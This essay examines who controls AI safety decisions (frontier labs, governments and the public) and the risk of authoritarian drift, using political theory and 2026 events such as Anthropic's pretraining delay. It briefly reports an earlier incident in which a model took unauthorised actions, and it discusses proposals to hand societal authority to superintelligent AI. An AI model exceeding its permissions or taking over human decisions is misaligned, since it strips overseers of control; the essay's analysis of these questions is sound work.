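# Expert, State and Public Control of AI Safety Decisions, and the Risk of Authoritarian Drift

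## What is being decided, who decides now, and what authoritarian drift means

An AI safety decision is a choice about which harms from artificial intelligence count, how much risk is acceptable, how to measure that risk, or whether anyone may train, release or use a given system. Executives and technical staff at a few companies make most of these decisions today, and government officials make most of the rest. The companies are called frontier labs because they train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Political theorists have long argued over how much power a democracy can give to experts, to officials in an emergency, or to private firms before citizens can no longer take it back. AI raises all three worries at once because the people who understand the models best also own them, and the harms they warn of are grave enough to make secrecy and haste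 look reasonable.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The announcement came in an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the start had moved from November to January because the company wanted better security and better alignment. The security was for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Alignment means a close match between what the model does and what people intend.

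Amodei wrote that no incident had forced Anthropic to delay training in November. An earlier pause, by contrast, followed two incidents that came to light in July, in one of which a model took unauthorised actions. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The November delay came eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

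"We recently decided," Amodei wrote. The closest thing to a public rule about who "we" are is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Under the version in force since July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, are told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway.

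It is less clear who could have overruled the two executives. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The founders choose the other three because they keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The board could presumably replace a chief executive. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to decide questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

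Employees have a narrow say. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one particular seat and put the matter to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays TechCrunch. Outside shareholders have less say. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that investors who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that stake until the case ends.

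The state had little formal part in the delay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes AI legislation in the United States as largely stalled. But the executive branch can act without new legislation. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic earlier in 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define. Officials can also press a lab to loosen its limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use. The people a stolen or misaligned model might hurt had no part in the November decision, even if most would have welcomed it.

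### Five parts of a safety decision

Choosing whether to train a model in November or in January depends on several other decisions: which harms count, how much risk is acceptable, how to measure risk, whether to proceed, and who enforces the answer. Different people can make each of these decisions.

Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risk. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research fast enough to threaten international security. Mass unemployment would not meet any of these thresholds. The company deals with other concerns in separate documents. It chose to use "catastrophic" in its plain meaning rather than adopt a statutory definition.

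Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), responding for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei and the AI Futures Project broadly agree about the danger but differ by years on how much caution it calls for.

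Anthropic changed its own standard in February 2026. Its policy had committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The third version of the policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if a careful lab stops while others carry on, the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but the company can change the policy with only the approval of its board, which consults the trust.

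Measurement looks like the most technical part, but it can determine how much oversight follows. Anthropic treats automated AI research as having arrived if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times the compute (the computing power used for training) and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. A doubled year then brings 9 × 9, an 81-fold gain. Somebody must judge whether a given year's gain was 81-fold or only 40-fold. Outside review of a significantly redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory only when the company concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, unless the trust asks for a review sooner.

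OpenAI's process for deciding whether to proceed partly resembles Anthropic's. An internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a stand-in decides. But OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. Stokel-Walker reports that it gives explicit authority to halt a release to a safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

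Enforcement is the weakest part of the voluntary system. Anthropic takes anonymous complaints from staff and commissions a roughly annual outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September to Amodei's comparison between outside monitors at Anthropic and bank regulators, arguing that bank regulators have an effect because they are backed by serious government penalties. Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection. He asks for mandatory testing by agencies or outside organisations they license, and for a power to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. None of that is law yet, so Karpf's objection still holds.

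The table gives a simplified picture of who holds each part today for general-purpose models.

| Part of the decision | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Labs; some state legislatures | Parliament and Council, through the AI Act | Central government agencies; national standards committee |
| How much risk is acceptable | Lab executives and boards | Labs, within the Act and a code of practice | Agencies and standards committee |
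| How to measure risk | Labs and the evaluators they invite; federal testers for some models | Labs, following the code; standards bodies for high-risk uses | Standards committee; labs run the tests |
| Whether to proceed | Lab executives; Commerce Department on foreign access | Labs; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Labs, after filing with the internet regulator for public services |
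| Who enforces | State attorneys general; courts, through liability suits | The Commission's AI Office; EU courts review it | Internet regulator and other agencies |

The public appears in no cell of the table. Americans and Europeans influence these decisions only indirectly, by electing legislators or by suing, and Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections. In Europe, elected bodies named the harms in a statute, but a lab still draws much of the line between tolerable and intolerable risk for its own model. In China, the state controls more parts of the decision and its list of harms is broader. A government with the power to define harms can count criticism as one of them. China's cybersecurity standards committee included content contrary to "core socialist values" among the safety risks in its 2024 requirements for generative AI.

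### Experts, authoritarians and accountability

Technocracy is rule in which experts make binding decisions because of their expertise, rather than only advising the officials who decide. Epistocracy gives more political power to people who know more, for instance through extra votes. Guardianship, Robert Dahl's term, is rule by a minority, justified by the claim that it is specially qualified to govern. Authoritarian rule is government by people whom the governed cannot remove in free and fair elections and whom no independent court, legislature or press can effectively check. Public control is the power of citizens, directly or through bodies answerable to them, to set, review and overturn decisions.

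That definition of authoritarian rule applies to little besides states. A company or a single ministry in a working democracy cannot be an authoritarian regime, but either can behave in ways that people under such a regime would recognise. The political scientist Marlies Glasius therefore focuses on practices rather than regimes in *What Authoritarianism Is … and Is Not* (2018). She defines an authoritarian practice as a pattern of conduct that sabotages accountability to the people over whom someone exerts control, through secrecy, disinformation or disabling their voice. A single withheld document would not qualify because it is not a pattern, and a missing complaints procedure would not be enough because sabotage requires someone to actively obstruct accountability. Glasius treats illiberal practices, which infringe people's autonomy and dignity, as a separate category, so a cruel policy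 that its makers openly defend before a parliament is not authoritarian in her sense.

Her account needs a clear idea of accountability. The usual one comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who treats it as a relation between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a board. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) sets out the three conditions: the forum can observe the conduct (information), require the decision-maker to justify it (debate), and impose consequences. Amodei's essay did well on information. Journalists and bloggers then questioned it at length, but none could require an answer, and no public body was ready to penalise the company if it had chosen to train in November.

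Expertise, election and accountability do not always go together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is an expert body with binding power, and by early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Rost rates its accountability for them "strong". The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of adverse events, and it can recall a manufacturer's product. Advisory committees and Congress question it. Rost describes the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design among his six cases. These are one researcher's ratings under his own framework, so they carry limited weight, but the facts about the FDA are easy to check.

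An elected leader with popular support can still escape accountability. Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency at the polls in 1990. In April 1992, with the army behind him, he closed Congress and suspended the courts, removing the institutions that could hold him accountable. Opinion polls showed that most Peruvians approved.

One company example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI was reckless. It is better evidence about accountability, because the board had the legal power to impose consequences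 but could not make them last a week.

### A test for drift

Authoritarian drift is a gradual loss of people's ability to learn of, contest and reverse the decisions of those in power. The test is whether fewer people can do these things after a change than before it, and whether the power has spread beyond its original purpose. Requiring reversibility goes further than Bovens does, since a legislature can punish an executive for releasing a model's weights to the public but cannot recall the copies.

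*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that domination is an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with others, whether or not anyone uses it. A lab or an agency may keep making good decisions while the means of stopping a bad one disappear. A test for authoritarian drift that looked only at results would miss this.

Anthropic's recent history is mixed. In early October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the agreement governing the trust was not public. By the end of the month the company had filed the agreement as part of its share offering, and Sharma could set out its terms. More people could then learn who controls the company, though the 10% threshold left few of them able to contest anything. The February change to the scaling policy was also mixed, since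 it introduced regular public Risk Reports but removed a firm commitment to which critics could have held the company. The six-week delay was decided without public control, but it was not drift, because it was public, easy to undo and gave Anthropic no new power over anybody.

The test has limits. It detects only change, so an arrangement that was closed from the start and stays closed will show no drift, however little the public controls it. A loss of openness can also be justified. For example, the public does not need to read the steps by which a model helped to design a pathogen. In such a case, the key question is whether someone independent of the decision-maker can see the withheld material and act on it.

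It is harder to judge whether a power has spread beyond its original purpose, because that purpose must have been stated at the outset. The Commerce Department based its order against Anthropic on concerns it did not define. If officials later used the same power for something else, outsiders would have no stated purpose to compare the new use with.

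## The case for leaving safety to experts, and the democratic reply

A loss of public control matters only if the public ought to have had control in the first place. Political thinkers have doubted this since Plato, and AI gives their doubts new force because the subject is hard and the possible harms are large. Applied to AI safety decisions, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some mistakes about AI would be impossible to undo.
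2. Avoiding them takes knowledge that few people have.
3. Experts have it, and ordinary citizens do not.
4. Experts will use it for the common good.
5. So experts should decide.

### Who has defended expert rule

In the *Republic*, Plato gave power to philosophers because they alone understood justice. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, rebuilt Plato's case for these guardians in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) to answer it. He chose nuclear weapons because probably no other subject gave the guardians a stronger case. *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he drew from the book and gave in Chile under military rule, lists what a true guardian would need: knowledge of what the public good is (moral knowledge), knowledge of how to achieve it (instrumental knowledge), and the will and ability to pursue it (virtue). Brutal regimes have often used this ideal to justify themselves.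 Dahl does not count that against it, since democratic ideals would fail an equally harsh test.

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, is probably the best-known living defender of epistocracy. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares electorates to juries. A defendant has a right to a jury that attends to the evidence and can understand it. Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right to a competent electorate, because elections also impose decisions by force on people who never agreed to them, and that most electorates fall short. Among the remedies he discusses is giving extra votes to people who pass a test of political knowledge. Another is a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws but not make them. A government could also record how people vote, who they are and how much they know, then estimate what the same public would choose if it were well informed.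 The veto would be the easiest to adapt to AI, since a panel of scientists could be allowed to block the release of a model but not to order one.

A more surprising defence starts from John Rawls, whose theory of justice is usually used to support democracy. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or generation. He thought they would insist on equal political liberty, including one person, one vote. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that people behind the veil would have reason not to insist on it. Because they might belong to any generation, they would want every earlier generation to have guarded against existential catastrophe, which would permanently destroy humanity's ability to live by its sense of justice and its ideas of a good life. The philosopher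 Toby Ord puts the total risk of such a catastrophe over the next century at about one in six.

Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracies always offer the best protection. A single vote almost never changes a result, so voters have little reason to study the issues or give up comfortable false beliefs, and sometimes they would lose friends by giving them up. Politicians want re-election, so they favour benefits that voters will see soon. The two philosophers suggest that a liberal but undemocratic system that nobody has tried might do better. They argue that we can doubt democracy is always best without having seen the alternatives, just as a gambler can doubt that a colt with three legs in casts will win every race without having seen the other horses.

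They conclude only that experimenting should be permitted. They do not claim to know which system would reduce the risk most, and they allow that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, could still make democracy a requirement of justice. They would keep freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties, and they rule out autocracy.

Speed is another reason for relying on experts. Ter-Minassian (2025), who presents both sides of the debate in *Democratizing AI Governance*, notes that AI develops faster than legislatures deliberate and that some high-stakes decisions need an immediate answer. Anthropic decided on its November delay in a short time, while a parliament would have struggled to do so before training was due to start.

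### When a mistake cannot be undone

The hardest premise for a democrat to answer is that some AI mistakes can't be undone. Dahl values democracy partly because people who can make mistakes can learn from them. That is a reason to tolerate many bad laws, but it doesn't help with extinction, which would leave no one to learn, or with model weights, which can't be recalled once copied.

But political arrangements can be irreversible too. Porter and Gibbons count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so giving power to rulers whom nobody can remove might lower one existential risk while raising another. Their call for experiments has the same problem, because someone must be able to end an experiment that fails, and people without a vote would have lost the ordinary means of doing so. A guarantee of basic liberties helps only if somebody outside the ruling group can enforce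 it.

Dahl makes a related point using minimax, the decision theory rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks minimax favours democracy, because an imperfect democracy is a misfortune while an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. His argument is weaker for AI than for most of the policies he had in mind, because minimax no longer clearly favours democracy if the worst outcome under democracy is human extinction. The comparison then depends on how likely each disaster is under each system, and no one has good estimates.

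The danger of irreversible harm also seems a better argument for giving several bodies a veto than for leaving the decision to experts alone. If a step cannot be undone, it makes sense to let the lab's own scientists, an outside regulator and a legislature each block it. An expert veto of Brennan's kind would fit this arrangement, provided that experts alone could not decide to go ahead.

The objection to democratic control that voters are short-sighted is weaker for AI than for asteroids. Porter and Gibbons observe that most existential risks are remote and each is unlikely, which makes them easy for elected politicians to ignore. Amodei has written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If it does, politicians elected in 2026 would still be in office and could expect voters to blame them for any harm it caused.

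### What experts know

A vote cannot settle technical questions, such as whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Ter-Minassian draws on the French philosopher of science Étienne Klein for this point and adds the example of COVID-19 lockdowns, when epidemiologists' judgement took precedence over public opinion. The example is weaker than it looks, because in most democracies politicians ordered the school closures and had to weigh children's schooling against older people's lives. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, but that knowledge could not settle how to make the trade.

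Dahl's main reply to guardianship rests on this difference between moral and technical knowledge. He discusses the moral questions that American nuclear planners had to answer, such as whether a state may threaten mass killing in order to prevent it, which targets it may hit, and when surrender is better than fighting on. A physicist or a general has no special training in these questions, and Dahl suspects that specialisation may even dull a person's moral sense. AI safety decisions also combine technical and moral questions. A biologist can estimate how much a model raises the chance of an attack, although value judgements can enter the estimate. But the biologist knows no better than a nurse or a patient how much extra risk is worth accepting for earlier cancer drugs.

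A defender of guardianship could propose training the experts in ethics. Dahl answers that no existing discipline combines the moral and technical understanding that governing requires. He suggests that anyone who thinks their own discipline does could test this by setting out policies in a dozen fields and letting specialists in each field judge them, though few would do well.

Experts also make mistakes within their own fields. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union did the same, as critics relying on common sense had predicted. This made arms control harder, and by 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. In 1982 the warning centre of North America's air defence command still lacked a reliable emergency power supply. Dahl uses such cases to show that planners neglected Murphy's law, that whatever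 can go wrong probably will. But these are selected failures, and he does not show that ordinary citizens would have avoided them.

Dahl is more convincing about choices under uncertainty. Suppose a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people choose the certain rescue. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths (400 die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies), most people choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. Dahl concludes that experts lose all their advantage when a decision combines uncertain odds with a choice between values. That goes a little too far, because experts can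 still tell which programmes are feasible, but their knowledge of epidemiology doesn't settle whether to gamble with 600 lives.

AI experts also disagree about basic facts. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports the exchange alongside Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI may learn to outsmart and control people within perhaps a decade. Hinton and LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the same line of work. Anyone who proposes leaving AI safety to experts has to say which experts, and who will choose them. At present investors and founders make much of that choice when they decide whose lab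 gets the money to train frontier models.

### Whether experts would serve the common good

In a *60 Minutes* interview that aired in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Anderson Cooper asked him, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Rogelberg writes that Amodei gave this as one reason he had always argued for regulation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety.

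The answer was candid, which is some evidence of good intentions, but competition can weaken those intentions. In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". The same month, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from the company and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. Although neither remark shows that Anthropic chose profit over safety in any particular case, both make it harder to assume that experts will always serve the common good, especially since they are about a company whose leaders appear to worry about safety more than most.

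*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises the story that godlike AI is inevitable and only its builders can keep humanity safe from it. The builders' fears could still be justified, even if the story also benefits them. But people who gain money and influence from a warning should not be the only ones to check it.

Dahl's deeper objection does not depend on anyone's motives. He distinguishes delegating authority, which the public can later take back, from alienating it, which is permanent. Under full guardianship, the public's only remedy would be revolution. Delegation can turn into alienation without a change in the law. In a passage of *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* quoted by the foreign-policy website FPIF, he supposes that most people do not know enough to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate. If so, they may keep their elections and still,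 in his words, "lose control over crucial decisions".

The frontier labs are not guardians in the full sense, because a legislature could pass a law overriding them. But legislators who wanted to do so would need to know what a capability threshold is, whether Anthropic's are in the right place, and what a redacted Risk Report has left out. Dahl described a similar problem with nuclear secrecy. The problem is not hopeless, because legislators can ask what happens when a model's safeguards fail without being able to train the model themselves. Ter-Minassian argues that many decisions about AI depend on effects that people readily understand, such as those on privacy and work, and points to courses that have taught policymakers enough science to use evidence well.

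Checks on experts are also hard to build into a system of guardianship. According to Dahl, none of the twentieth-century authoritarian regimes that claimed to be the true guardians of the common good found a satisfactory way to select guardians, train them and remove the ones who failed. Subordinates told rulers what they wanted to hear, and the rulers' eccentricities went unchecked. A defender of expert rule could add courts, elections and an independent press to prevent this. But the experts would then hold delegated power within a democracy, an arrangement Dahl accepts.

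### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if experts know best and are trustworthy, it does not follow that they should decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, imagines someone telling the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others by standards that do not depend on a vote, and that some people know those standards better, but he denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule.

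A surgeon may know that an operation is the best treatment, but that does not entitle her to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Citizens cannot each refuse a law in this way, because it binds everyone. Estlund therefore asks whether a system of rule could be justified to every reasonable point of view. He thinks rule by the wise could not, because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. Any test of wisdom might also favour a group with biases that nobody has noticed. That worry applies to AI, because many employees of the American frontier labs live around San Francisco, studied similar subjects and hold shares in the company whose products they assess.

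Brennan replies, with good reason, that a majority of badly informed voters also gives orders to people who disagree with it, so one could ask what gives the majority the right to rule. He thinks incompetence can disqualify a ruler even if competence does not entitle anyone to rule. Estlund partly meets this point, because he thinks democracy's authority depends in part on a tendency to make better decisions than chance would. The two philosophers disagree mostly about how well real electorates perform and whether a test of competence could be fair. Neither of their principles rules out an expert regulator that a legislature creates, supervises and can abolish.

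In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society and the trade-offs between them, while politicians, officials and experts find the means. For AI, citizens might decide through their representatives how much risk of mass casualties they would accept for faster medical progress. Scientists would then design the tests and safeguards that keep the risk below that level. Brennan discusses a similar scheme, in which people vote only on values, as one possible form of epistocracy, so a democracy that relies on experts can closely resemble a mild epistocracy.

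It is hard to know whether the experts are pursuing the chosen aims. Christiano's later work describes some ways to check. Rival experts can expose one another's mistakes. People with partial expertise, such as journalists and legislators' advisers, can follow enough of the argument to explain it to others. Politicians can also use expert opinion as a filter, discarding policies that no serious body of specialists thinks would work and choosing among the rest.

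Christiano's division between aims and means fails if the aim is vague. If a legislature asks only for "safe" AI, the experts will in effect choose the aim as well. The choice of means can also be a moral one. Dahl's question of whether to aim missiles at cities or military bases is about means, yet few choices have graver moral consequences. The division therefore works best if citizens and their representatives can reopen the choice of means when they learn what it involves.

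### How well a crowd can judge

So far the democratic reply has mostly conceded that experts make better technical decisions. Some democrats do not concede that much. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a large group of mediocre judges can outperform a good one. Take an odd number of voters, *n*, choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

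$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term gives the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every value of *k* that makes a majority. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. If voters are worse than chance, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time.

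Independence matters as much as competence. Suppose 21 of the 101 voters copy their opinion from one newspaper, which is itself right 55% of the time. They then vote as a block, and the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to about 58%. If 41 copy it, the other 60 almost never outvote them when the newspaper is wrong, so the majority does no better than the newspaper. Real voters share newspapers, parties and now chatbots, so the jury theorem gives a poor estimate of an election's likely accuracy.

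It can also favour experts. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time will produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. Matching them would take roughly 245 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. But if the five experts trained at the same lab, rely on the same internal tests and make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 80% of the time, which is worse than the 101 independent citizens. This gives an AI regulator a practical reason to hire people from outside the labs.

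Nobody knows whether citizens would be right more than half the time about AI safety. Most people would be guessing whether a particular safeguard will withstand a determined hacker, and shared misconceptions could push them below 50%. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but the question of how much risk to accept may not have one in the required sense.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, gives a broader argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She wants citizens to deliberate before they vote, because people with different backgrounds notice different problems and think of different solutions. She draws on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers search for the best answer, but the strongest individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. A random group from a large pool can therefore outperform them, provided every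 member is reasonably capable and the members get stuck in different places. Landemore argues that the safest policy is to include everybody, or a sample of citizens chosen by lot, because no one can predict which perspectives a political problem will require.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that Hong and Page's assumptions nearly guarantee their result, so their model is weak evidence about actual politics. Landemore's argument does not depend entirely on that model. A schoolteacher or a call centre worker may think of harms from a new AI model that a security researcher would miss, which is a good reason to hear them when deciding which harms count, though much less reason to ask them whether the AI model's weights are secure.

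### Rule by a machine that knows more

If superior knowledge gave people the right to rule, it would give the same right to an AI system that knew more than any expert. An AI researcher who relied on this argument for expert control would eventually have to hand control to such a system. Defenders of human experts can reply that ruling also requires virtue, and that nobody can yet verify that an AI system's aims are good. That reply is strong today, but it would no longer work if alignment research succeeded. Estlund's objection would still apply, because being right about everything would not by itself give a machine authority over anyone.

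The AI companies argued about a version of this in public in November 2026. The previous month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had told an audience at Harvard that the industry shared a "silent consensus" that AI would replace humans as the driving force of society. As The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, he said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Their reasoning resembled the case for self-driving cars, in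 which keeping a human in charge looks irrational once statistics show that the machine is safer.

The comparison with cars is limited. Statistics can show which driver is better because nearly everyone agrees that fewer road deaths are better. People agree less about how a society should divide its wealth or how much danger it should accept, and a safety record cannot settle those questions.

Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views of Anthropic's staff, but Amodei's remarks were on the record. In February he had told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over in "safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. That remark is hard to reconcile with guardianship, because it accepts worse decisions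 to keep people in control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Two rivals had already objected to the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei answered the Axios report within hours. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will and said that neither efficiency nor security was worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination. In an argument much like Dahl's, he compared the question to old debates about autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government.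 Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei opposes letting AI govern but is more favourable to letting it complete tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit this distinction if the term safety-critical cases refers to cars and hospitals. The idea of AI systems distributing a society's resources fits less well, though he offered it as one possibility, not as a plan.

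Within AI safety itself, the distinction is hard to maintain. Writing code, designing a safety test and summarising the results are all tasks, and The Straits Times reported that Claude already wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September. If AI systems did all three for the next model, the executive who signed the Risk Report would still formally decide, but would choose among options the systems had prepared. Amodei sees part of this danger, since he wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps to build its successors. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears a time when "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People could then no longer understand the terms on which they were delegating anything.

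Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, because they spoke of human control without building anything different. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him. OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November in its *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would require developers to show that safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold. In a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. That answers the claim that solving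 alignment would make it safe to hand over authority. But the limits would be "evolving", which Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought was a fancy way of having no limits at all.

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that the executives are debating the wrong decision, because a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology. Amodei told CBS in September that he could accept "some kind of joint governance" by a group of elected governments, though he was unsure about handing over the company and expected the work to take years. If he is right that powerful AI could arrive in 2027, such a body might start work after the most important choices had been made. Lovely also asserts, without evidence, that no public would vote to build AI that replaces its labour.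 Elected governments could have restricted frontier training at any time and mostly have not. Their inaction is a weak form of consent, because few voters have ever been asked the question.

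## How value choices enter technical judgements of risk

Having citizens choose the aims and experts find the means assumes that experts can do their part without choosing aims. Philosophers of science have doubted this since at least the 1950s. Their doubt concerns ordinary, honest science, so it would apply even to a lab with no competitors whose staff owned no shares.

### How sure is sure enough

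Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and weighing it requires a value judgement.

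Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. For example, the same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single standard of proof suits both. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%. This answer is not fully convincing, because she could report a range instead, or attach conditions to her conclusion, as some of the critics listed in *Inductive Risk* propose. Jeffrey's advice is still useful in politics because it helps people see who is making the value judgement.

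Suppose everyone follows it. Scientists estimate the probability *p* that a new model will cause some serious harm. Releasing the model brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not, while holding it back brings neither. The average gain from release is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive when

$$p<\frac{B}{B+L}$$

Two panels study the same evidence and agree that the probability of harm, *p*, is 3%. The first thinks the harm would be 9 times as bad as the benefit is good, so *L* = 9*B* and it accepts any risk below 10%. It votes for release because it expects an average gain of 0.97*B* − 0.27*B* = 0.7*B*. The second panel sets *L* at 99*B*, which lowers the threshold to 1%, and votes against release because it expects an average loss of 2*B*. A better test could end the disagreement by moving the estimate below 1% or above 10%. While the estimate stays between those figures,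 the panels disagree only about values, and hiring more scientists will not settle that.

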